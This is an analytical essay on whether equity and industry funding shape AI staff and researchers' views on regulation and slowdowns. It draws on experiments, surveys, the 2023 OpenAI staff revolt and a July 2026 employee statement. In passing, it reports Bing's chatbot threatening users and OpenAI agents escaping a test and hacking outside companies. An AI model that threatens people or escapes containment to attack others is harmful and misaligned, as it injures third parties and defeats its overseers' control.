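Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, while an index fund owns shares in hundreds. Suppose a developer's hasty release would raise its value by 10 but enable cyberattacks that reduced the combined value of other companies by 30. A founder who owned only the developer's shares would favour the release. A fund that owned 5 percent of every company would gain 0.5 and lose 1.5, so it would prefer the developer to wait. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) describes this reasoning as the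 increasingly influential "universal owner" theory, which holds that index funds have an incentive to reduce the harm companies do to one another.

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) gives three reasons not to rely on this incentive to address climate change. Index funds bear only a fraction of the social cost, most companies are private or have a controlling owner, and fund managers run dozens of funds whose interests conflict. The first two apply readily to AI. Much of the harm would fall on people without lowering share prices. OpenAI is private, and Anthropic's founders control a majority of the general shareholder vote through their special share. Company managers may also give little thought to what diversified owners want. *Who's Paying Attention?* (Gilje, Gormley and Levit, 2018) found that overlapping ownership had grown far more than managers' motive to consider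 how their decisions affected other companies.

Index investors also have a large stake in AI, despite being diversified. According to Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026), seven large companies with exposure to AI made up about 35 percent of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. If a slowdown cut their value by 20 percent, someone with $100,000 in the index would lose about $7,000. To be worth that loss to them, the slowdown would have to reduce their risk of death by about 1 in 2,000.

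Shareholders have so far given little support to proposals for closer oversight of AI. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received an average of 7.6 percent of the vote in 2026, down from 21.4 percent in 2024. Part of the reason is that founders hold 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta, while owning less than a fifth of either company's economic value. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimated the results without the shares that carry ten votes each, almost all of which insiders hold. On that estimate, support for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses for AI was 37.6 percent rather than 12.2 percent, and support for a report on AI-generated misinformation was 28.6 percent rather than 9.3 percent. Outside shareholders were therefore much more favourable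 than the official results suggest, but most still voted no. Because these proposals asked for reports and oversight, the votes are weak evidence of whether the same shareholders would support slower development.

### Limited liability and the race between companies

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose a company worth 20 considers a release with a 90 percent chance of earning it 5 and a 10 percent chance of causing damage of 100. If all the damage is counted, the release loses 5.5 on average. But the shareholders can lose only 20, so they gain 2.5 on average, and whoever is harmed bears the rest of the damage.

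Anthropic's shareholders have more than a trillion dollars to lose, so limited liability distorts their incentives mainly where the damage could be catastrophic. For a small developer, the distortion begins at much lower levels of damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, on the expectation that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures. Limited liability does not protect an owner's life, so it encourages risks to other people's property more than risks of human extinction.

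Competition can make even those extreme risks seem worth taking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

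Gan chose the limit that was best for the developers, ignoring customers and everyone else who might be harmed. Purely selfish owners could therefore want a slowdown that bound every developer, although none would choose that pace alone. The 18 months and the 75 percent are less informative than this reasoning, because they come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce a race of that speed. Gan also expects that the AI safety accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own pace.

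Models suggest that self-interested companies might slow down without a law, depending on the risk of disaster and what they expect their rivals to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. At low risk, both companies race. At high risk, restraint is a stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies, and racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can persist, so a company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses a slightly different model, finds that a company facing high risk wants to stop only if its rival stops too, and that companies with too little trust in each other race until disaster strikes. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said that they would prefer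 a pause if all their competitors paused. An owner facing high risk would say this whether they were selfish or sincerely worried.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a catastrophe does not affect a company's decision to wait or deploy, because the catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. That would be true of a company that thought its own restraint could not reduce the danger, but a company whose choices affect what its rivals do has a selfish reason to hold back.

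Whether a company is ahead or behind in the AI race may matter too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led participants to make less safe choices. This result came from an exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game, so it is only weak evidence about real companies.

### Predictions

A company that sincerely worried about safety would take some of the same positions as a selfish one. The most informative cases are therefore rules that would make AI safer at the expense of the company supporting them. If financial self-interest alone determined people's positions, we would expect the following:

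- **Testing and liability:** A leading developer supports testing rules with high fixed costs if it expects to gain market share, and opposes liability rules, because its exposure to damages grows with its sales. Small developers oppose both unless they are exempt.
- **Suppliers and investors:** Companies that sell to the whole industry, such as Nvidia, oppose any rule that reduces total spending on AI, whichever developer benefits. So do investors with stakes in many developers.
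- **Federal preemption:** Most developers want one national law in place of many state laws. Those that gain from costly rules want the national law to be strict, and those that only lose from them want it to be weak.
- **Changes of fortune:** A developer that loses its lead stops supporting rules that favour the leader. Continued support would be evidence of another motive.
- **Slowdowns:** Developers that think the risk is high endorse limits that bind all their competitors but refuse to slow down alone. A company that gave up substantial revenue without any such agreement would contradict this.
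- **Individuals:** Among people who agree about the danger, those with a larger part of their wealth in AI oppose delay more strongly.

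## Does holding a stake change what people believe?

Even a selfish owner's willingness to accept a delay depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If owning shares made them think AI was less dangerous, the shares would affect their position in two ways, by making a delay more expensive for them and by making it seem less necessary.

AI staff choose their own jobs and investments, so the best evidence comes from other fields, where researchers have given people stakes at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference in their later opinions probably comes from the stake or something that came with it.

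### Predicting a judge's award

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both players predicted how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded, and earned a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. If they failed, the driver paid the judge's award of $30,560 and each side paid $25,000 in legal fees. This left the motorcyclist with 56 cents and the driver with $4.44, less than each would have had if they had settled for the judge's figure at the start.

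Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. In the first group, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second. The experimenters had expected this because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. In a series of experiments with the same case, players assigned the role of motorcyclist predicted awards almost twice as large as those assigned the role of driver. Most players presumably believed their own predictions, since the experimenters paid for accuracy and exaggerating would have cost them money.

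Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, pairs who knew their roles first settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favoured the one in which knowing one's role first had no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because the pairs' biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlement. That judgement seems generous. The replication leaves it uncertain how often biased beliefs prevent a deal, and the original experiment's figures are probably too high.

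Warning people about the bias did not help. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that players who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating worked much better. In an experiment with 98 business students, the average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in pairs given this instruction and $21,783 in the other pairs. Only 4 percent of the pairs given the instruction failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the rest. The instruction also mentioned that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, so some students may have been following a hint, but the earlier warnings had also contained a hint and had no effect. With only 49 pairs, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

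Professionals may be as prone to this bias as students. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found it among experienced negotiators for Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. The study did not assign sides at random, and Autor notes that the negotiators may have answered strategically. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience corrects the bias, because a lawyer would have to lose many cases to notice a pattern and could always blame the judges.

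Assigning someone a role in a lawsuit gives them a side to support as well as a financial interest, and these experiments do not separate their effects. People take sides even when they have no money at stake. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a film of a rough football game between their universities, and each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did. An AI company's employee might therefore keep defending the company out of loyalty after selling all their shares.

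### Giving people shares at random

Two experiments come closer to testing how owning shares affects political opinions. For *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the 2015 election. They randomly offered 1,036 of them either assets tracking Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indexes, or vouchers to invest in an index. These were initially worth about $50 or $100. Participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week and lost that tenth if they did not enter a decision, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

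The researchers put their political questions in separate surveys and hid these among more than a hundred others sent to the same people. When asked what the study could teach researchers, only one participant mentioned the elections. This makes it unlikely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Moves towards peace tend to raise the prices of both Israeli and Palestinian shares, so shareholders stood to gain if parties that wanted new peace talks did well. Those parties, which Israelis call the left, won 24.8 percent of the vote in the control group and 30.9 percent among people offered assets. The right won 35.8 percent in the control group and 31.2 percent among people offered assets. After adjusting for people's previous votes and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the left's gain at 5.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10.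 The sample contained too many centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. Weighting it to match the electorate reduced the left's gain to 4.3 points but increased the right's loss to 5.1.

Financial self-interest is a poor explanation for these votes, because one vote could not noticeably change the value of a $100 portfolio. Jha and Shayo had also closed a third of the portfolios the weekend before the election, and the people who no longer held assets shifted at least as much as the others. Following the market appears to have made people think more about the economic costs of the conflict. They became more willing to accept specific concessions for peace and rated the economic benefits of an agreement more highly. The effect on how they intended to vote was still there a year later.

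If owning shares changes people's opinions in this way, selling the shares may not reverse the change. Comparing AI staff's opinions before and after they sell could then miss an influence that began years earlier, and an official who sells AI investments on taking office may keep the opinions they formed as an investor.

Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment in England, published in 2021 as *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. Their VoxEU summary, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, describes a national sample of 2,700 adults, 60 percent of whom had never invested in the stock market. The researchers gave 1,560 randomly chosen people £50 to invest over six weeks. The main group traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. For comparison, other participants traded with play money, or in assets whose value depended on the results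 of American sports teams.

People who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift equaled 11 to 14 percent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and the effect of trading largely lasted for a year. They also moved to the right on taxation and the regulation of markets, but not on unemployment benefits. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by 7.5 percentage points, from about 24 percent. How well someone's investments performed made little difference.

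The researchers detected no effect of trading with play money and no statistically significant effect of the sports assets. They conclude that contact with real companies and markets, rather than the excitement of winning and losing, changed people's values. This is plausible, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the groups differ. The sports assets also produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

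Neither experiment shows that shareholders' beliefs became less accurate. The Israeli participants did better on tests of financial knowledge after trading, and they may have learned something true about the damage conflict does. Someone who knew only that owning shares had changed participants' votes could not tell whether to discount their new opinions or learn from them.

The experiments also leave out the situation that matters most for AI, in which someone owns shares in a company that a law would hurt. Jha and Shayo avoided companies with obvious links to the conflict. They expected that large stakes in companies that profit from conflict would weaken the effect.

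### Research paid for by interested companies

Medicine has the longest record of comparing what researchers conclude with who pays them. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The reviews' quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not explain the difference.

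*Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, an article on the industry's methods, cites a similar contrast in e-cigarette research. Among 94 publications, 95.1 percent of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7 percent of those with tobacco funding.

The differences are smaller for drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' methods were no worse by the usual checks, and they were better at concealing from patients and doctors who was receiving which treatment. However, their conclusions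 matched their results less often.

These are all correlations, because nobody assigned the sponsors at random. A tobacco company can look for scientists who already doubt that passive smoking is harmful, and a drug company can pay for trials of the products it has most reason to think will succeed. Either way, sponsored research would look more favourable even if the money never changed a researcher's mind. Cochrane's reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than their comparison alone can support.

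Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, removed one of these explanations by looking at psychiatric trials that compared exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. For example, according to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three with other funding. (Three trials are very few, so this pair of drugs is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.)

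Publication bias, the tendency for unfavourable results to stay unpublished, was an important cause of the sponsorship effect, while the length of the trials, the doses and the types of patients did not explain it. A company that runs ten honest trials and publishes only the six with favourable results will mislead doctors without biasing any researcher. Oostrom suggests that registering trials before they start may solve the problem, since outsiders can then see which results are missing.

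Researchers who receive personal payments from companies are in a position closer to a shareholder's. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined 195 drug trials published in 2013. In 132 of them, lead researchers had financial ties to the drug industry, such as consulting fees. Of those trials, 103 (78 percent) had positive results, compared with 33 of the other 63 (52 percent). The difference remained after adjusting for who funded each trial. Here too, causation could run the other way, because companies may prefer to hire researchers whose trials succeed.

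In one case, internal documents show that a sponsor changed a review's conclusion. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) compares drafts of a scientific review that the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned in 1997. The first draft, by the consultant Frank Sullivan and a co-author, concluded that smoking during pregnancy and smoking around a baby after birth each raised the risk of sudden infant death. The company's scientific executives then sent Sullivan comments and met with him. The published version called the effect of smoke after birth "less well established." By 2004, other medical papers had cited the review at least 19 times. The company's choice of consultant cannot explain the change, because Sullivan had first concluded that smoke after birth did raise the risk. But the drafts cannot show whether the executives persuaded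 him or he gave a client what it wanted.

### Disclosure

Sullivan's review disclosed that Philip Morris had paid for it, but not that the company's executives had helped shape the text, which readers needed to know even more. An AI researcher who declares "I own shares in Anthropic" could leave a similar gap, because readers would not know from this whether the shares are worth $1,000 or $10 million, or whether the company edited the article.

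Fully disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if it was too high suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure seems to have made some advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and others may have exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little, and they earned less with disclosure than without it.

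The advisers in this experiment were strangers who had no reputation to protect and could not avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and found that disclosure led more of them to avoid one. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging people from acquiring an interest than by helping an audience correct for it.

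Audiences can also discount research too much because of who funded it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the stated funder. Doctors trusted the trials less when the stated funder was a drug company, even when the methods were rigorous.

People who hear a declaration of interest can't tell from it how far to adjust. To adjust correctly in the coin experiment, an estimator would have needed to know that conflicted advisers suggested about $8 more than honest ones. Legislators have no comparable figure for AI engineers. They could learn more by asking engineers to list the strongest arguments against their own views. A similar instruction worked in the lawsuit experiment, and the answers would be useful even if the engineers remained biased.

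### How much carries over to AI?

An engineer with $10 million of Anthropic shares holds 100,000 times as much as the largest stake Jha and Shayo gave any participant. The effect on opinion evidently does not grow in proportion to the money. Assigning people $50 of assets changed their opinions almost as much as assigning them $100, and the players in the lawsuit experiment became biased with only a few dollars at stake. The effect may still be a good deal larger at an AI company, because staff hold their shares for years rather than weeks, follow the company's fortunes every day, and work among colleagues with the same interest.

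A large stake can also make someone more careful. An engineer deciding whether to sell has good reason to predict the company's revenue accurately, because a mistake could cost millions. But the engineer gets no such reward for being right about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Their private estimate has almost no effect on whether one happens, and an optimistic estimate makes the job more pleasant.

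Forecasts of this kind are also hard to correct. The lawsuit players were predicting a figure that already existed, and could learn within the hour how far off they were. If an engineer believes that companies will be able to control AI systems far more capable than today's, nobody can test that belief now, and if a disaster proved it wrong, the lesson would come too late to help. Babcock and colleagues thought that even lawyers, who receive verdicts regularly, rarely learn to correct their bias. AI forecasters have more room to interpret the evidence in their own favour.

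The experiments also gave stakes to people who had not asked for them, whereas AI staff choose their employers. In England, trading changed the views of left-wing participants more than those of right-wing participants, who already held views closer to the ones trading encouraged. If AI shares work in the same way, they may have little effect on the views of an engineer who was optimistic before joining, and more on those of one who joined because they were worried. Most of the optimism at a typical company would then exist because optimists choose to work there, while shares would have the strongest effect on its safety researchers. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by surveying new recruits and repeating the survey a few years later.

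The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Owning AI shares might make people more hostile to regulation, as Margalit and Shayo's results on markets suggest. But it would also lead them to read more about AI, including its accidents, much as the Israeli shareholders became more aware of what conflict could cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that a survey found 70 percent of AI company staff opposed a bill, compared with 40 percent of similar people elsewhere. If owning shares shifted opinion by 6 percentage points, about as much as in Israel, it would account for a fifth of the 30-point gap. The other 24 points would have to come from selection, loyalty, better knowledge of the technology, or a financial effect much larger than any researchers have measured with stakes of $100.

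## Do researchers and staff paid by the AI industry take different positions?

If money shapes what people say about AI, staff at AI companies should take different positions from university researchers, who have less to gain from the industry. The comparison is hard to make because many university researchers have also taken the industry's money.

### Industry ties at universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked for such ties among 267 computer-science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants, jobs and fellowships from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose research funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted past employment and support during graduate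 study, 125 of 148 professors (84 percent) had some tie.

These percentages leave out the professors who had published too little to classify, about 45 percent of the total. Depending on how many of them had ties, the share of all professors with a tie could be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent. The count also treats an internship during a doctorate the same as a large current grant. Ties were at least as common among professors who had published on AI ethics as among their colleagues, with 32 of the 33 whose history was known having one. But all four universities are elite institutions, where industry money is concentrated, and the figures are about six years old.

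Later studies have counted the employers that authors list on their papers, which covers far more people but misses grants, consulting fees and shares. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65 percent of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg call every paper with a company affiliation a conflict of interest, which stretches the term. A Google engineer who publishes under Google's name may not have promised anyone impartial judgement, and readers can see the employer.

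The results also depend heavily on the method. Bosten and Kleinberg put the 2022 industry share at 36 percent, while *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) gives 13.3 percent for the same year and archive of papers. The two figures probably cover different conferences and use different lists of companies.

Researchers can depend on a company without receiving money from it. Aitken and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers from a leading conference in 2022 and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning a model that someone else had already trained on large amounts of data. Companies had produced nearly all of these. Academics might fear losing access to the systems they study if they annoy a developer. Aitken and colleagues stress that this reliance does not prove capture, because nobody knows what the academics would have studied otherwise.

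None of these studies tested whether industry ties changed researchers' conclusions. In medicine, reviewers can compare company-funded and independent trials of the same drug, but few AI policy questions have been tested so uniformly. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest instead comparing each researcher's papers from before and after they took a job in industry.

The evidence about researchers who already work for a company is more direct. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. Readers of the resulting papers could not tell which sentences the scientists would have written anyway. Google itself questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a group that had criticised the company, because the software company Oracle had paid for that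 work.

### The missing affiliations in a policy article

In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that legislators should require strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies and that the article did not mention these ties. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, including Databricks and Together.ai.

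According to a disclaimer added to the article in October 2024, several of its authors had affiliations besides the universities listed, and the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues reply that this still does not disclose the conflicts. They are right, because a legislator who reads the disclaimer cannot learn from it which authors have a stake, or in what.

It is unclear whether the stakes influenced the article. Twelve co-authors whom Casper and colleagues did not accuse of hiding anything also endorsed its argument. The article also called for incident reporting and for tests in which outsiders try to make models misbehave. Both could cost AI companies money, although the article did not say what role regulators should play in either.

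The best objection to the article is that companies hold much of the evidence it says legislators should wait for. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want legislators to begin with rules that make companies produce evidence. This objection would be just as strong if none of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties.

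### Surveys of researchers

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. About two thirds worked at universities and a fifth at private companies.

| View | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| Little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
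| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |

With groups of roughly 670 and 210 people, chance alone could produce a gap of 7 or 8 points, and only the first difference is well above that. On that question, the university experts answered almost exactly as the general public did, 59 percent of whom lacked confidence in companies. Only 17 percent of the public expected the overall impact of AI to be positive, and on this question the university experts were much closer to the company experts. People who work on AI are far more optimistic about it than people who don't, whoever pays them, and company experts differ from university experts mainly in trusting companies more.

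Company experts may trust companies because they own shares in them or have seen careful work that outsiders don't see, or they may have gone into industry because they already trusted it. Other characteristics matter more than the employer for some opinions. Among the same experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive impact, a gap more than three times as large as the one between companies and universities. Only 12 percent of the people Pew approached took part. The survey's "private companies" include every kind of business, so many of the company experts probably had no stake in a frontier developer.

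Employers made even less difference to researchers' estimates of the worst outcome. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, the median probability of AI causing human extinction was 5 percent in both industry and academia. It was 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the question and 10 percent among those who had graduated from universities in Asia. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes. Their median probability that the most advanced AI would be "on balance good" was 30 percent, against 25 percent in academia. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a shared median of 5 percent could hide some disagreement. Still, the shared median is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry researchers have persuaded themselves the danger isn't real.

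*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to compare AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, but had only 111 participants. If they were evenly divided, each group would have 37 people, and a 20-percentage-point gap between two groups could be due to chance.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of money, because they group people by employer. A professor may have founded a start-up, while a company's data scientist may own no shares. If Abdalla and Abdalla's figures are roughly right, the academic groups also include many people with past industry ties, which could make the effect of money look smaller than it is. The surveys also predate most of the growth in the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, so respondents had much smaller financial stakes than they would now.

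### The staff revolt at OpenAI

Staff actions are also evidence, since surveys record only what people say. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had a great deal of money at stake when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

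The staff had been expecting a tender offer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review, reports that after Altman's dismissal outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale went ahead after he returned and closed in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300 percent, but it is 176 percent. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were worth about $2.8 million at the later one, and might have been worth nothing if most of the staff had left.

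An employee who cared only about money would therefore have signed, but so would one who admired Altman or was angry that the board had explained so little. Some may have signed because nearly everyone around them had. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman, yet he signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the board's actions. More than 90 percent of staff signed, so the signatories must also have included many recent recruits who had little equity to protect.

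### Do staff with equity push companies towards profit?

The Harvard chapter uses the revolt to explain how a company can lose its social mission. It starts from a theory about listed companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A bidder might offer a good price for a clean company, planning to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell even if they would rather the company stayed clean. A board that fears such a bid will start polluting first, to keep the share price up. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

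OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent pressure for profit by shielding their boards from shareholders, but they also gave claims on future profits to their staff and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple the company by withdrawing.

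Equity also gives employees a reason to want their company to take more risk. An employee with only a salary gains little if a risky decision succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, so they prefer a cautious employer. An employee with shares gains more from a success. Most workers would still worry about losing their job, but skilled AI engineers can easily find another. A start-up usually can't avoid this effect by paying them cash instead of shares, because it rarely has enough to compete for them.

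The revolt is good evidence that staff have this power. OpenAI's board had no shareholders to answer to, yet the company's employees overturned its most important decision in five days. The revolt is much weaker evidence that they used the power to protect their shares. It would help to know whether the employees with the most unsold equity were the most eager to sign the letter, but the signatures can't show this because almost everyone signed. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened.

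It is also uncertain whether the chapter's proposed remedies would work. A company could award staff more shares if it met safety targets, but whoever measured safety would then control everyone's pay. An award that pays out after three years would do little to discourage research that might prove dangerous in twenty years. The chapter also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. These would let the company pay staff in cash, but too few investors would probably buy them.

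A better test of the argument would be a case where the staff's financial interest conflicted with the company's safety mission.

### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

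The list had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.

Anthropic's staff, who had the most equity at stake, were the most likely to sign the open letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of them had signed at the time, compared with 3.3 percent of staff at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The estimate is rough because it takes the number of employees from LinkedIn. But if equity determined people's positions, the order should have been reversed, because Anthropic's staff have fortunes tied to a single AI company,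 while the value of a Google employee's shares also depends on search advertising.

How much this counts against the superstakeholder argument depends on what signing cost the signers. Suppose the statement raised the chance of a binding slowdown by 1 percentage point, and a slowdown would cut the value of an engineer's $10 million of shares by 20 percent. The engineer's expected loss from the statement would be $20,000, and an equal share of that for each of the 1,134 signatures would be about $18. People can afford to say what they believe when it costs them so little, much as the Israeli shareholders could when they voted.

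Signing was unlikely to damage anyone's career at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, or at OpenAI, where the chief scientist had. Both companies endorsed the statement within about a day. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names. Some may have expected trouble, and others may have wanted privacy.

The request was also mild. Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, emphasised that it asked for preparations, not a change of pace now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that it was "softpedaling". Signatories who left comments disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore,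 also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors advanced.

Even a selfish owner could have signed the statement, because it asked for the means to slow the whole frontier together. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies that face a high risk of disaster want to slow down only if their rivals do too. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave this reason in his comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The statement is therefore poor evidence that the signatories would accept a loss their competitors did not share.

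The employees' signatures are better evidence about what they believe. A week before they signed, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development, and in September he and Amodei both called for it to slow down, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026). The financial interests of OpenAI and Anthropic employees had not changed in that week. If the hack persuaded some of them to sign, their large financial stakes did not stop them from responding to bad news about their own industry.

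About 96 percent of staff at the three largest employers had not signed the statement by the first evening. Many may not have heard of it until it was published, so they did not necessarily disagree with it. But we can't assume that the signatories' views represent those of AI staff in general.

### People who gave up money, or risked it

Daniel Kokotajlo took a much greater financial risk than anyone who only signed the statement. When he refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, he risked losing equity that made up most of what he owned, and he could not know that the company would back down. He stood to gain only the freedom to speak, so money cannot explain his choice.

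Other people accepted the terms. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, said after the company released him from the agreement that he had signed solely to avoid losing his vested equity. His account is unusually clear evidence that people can stay silent for money without changing their minds. Because the agreement was confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many people signed, as Hilton did, or refused, as Kokotajlo did.

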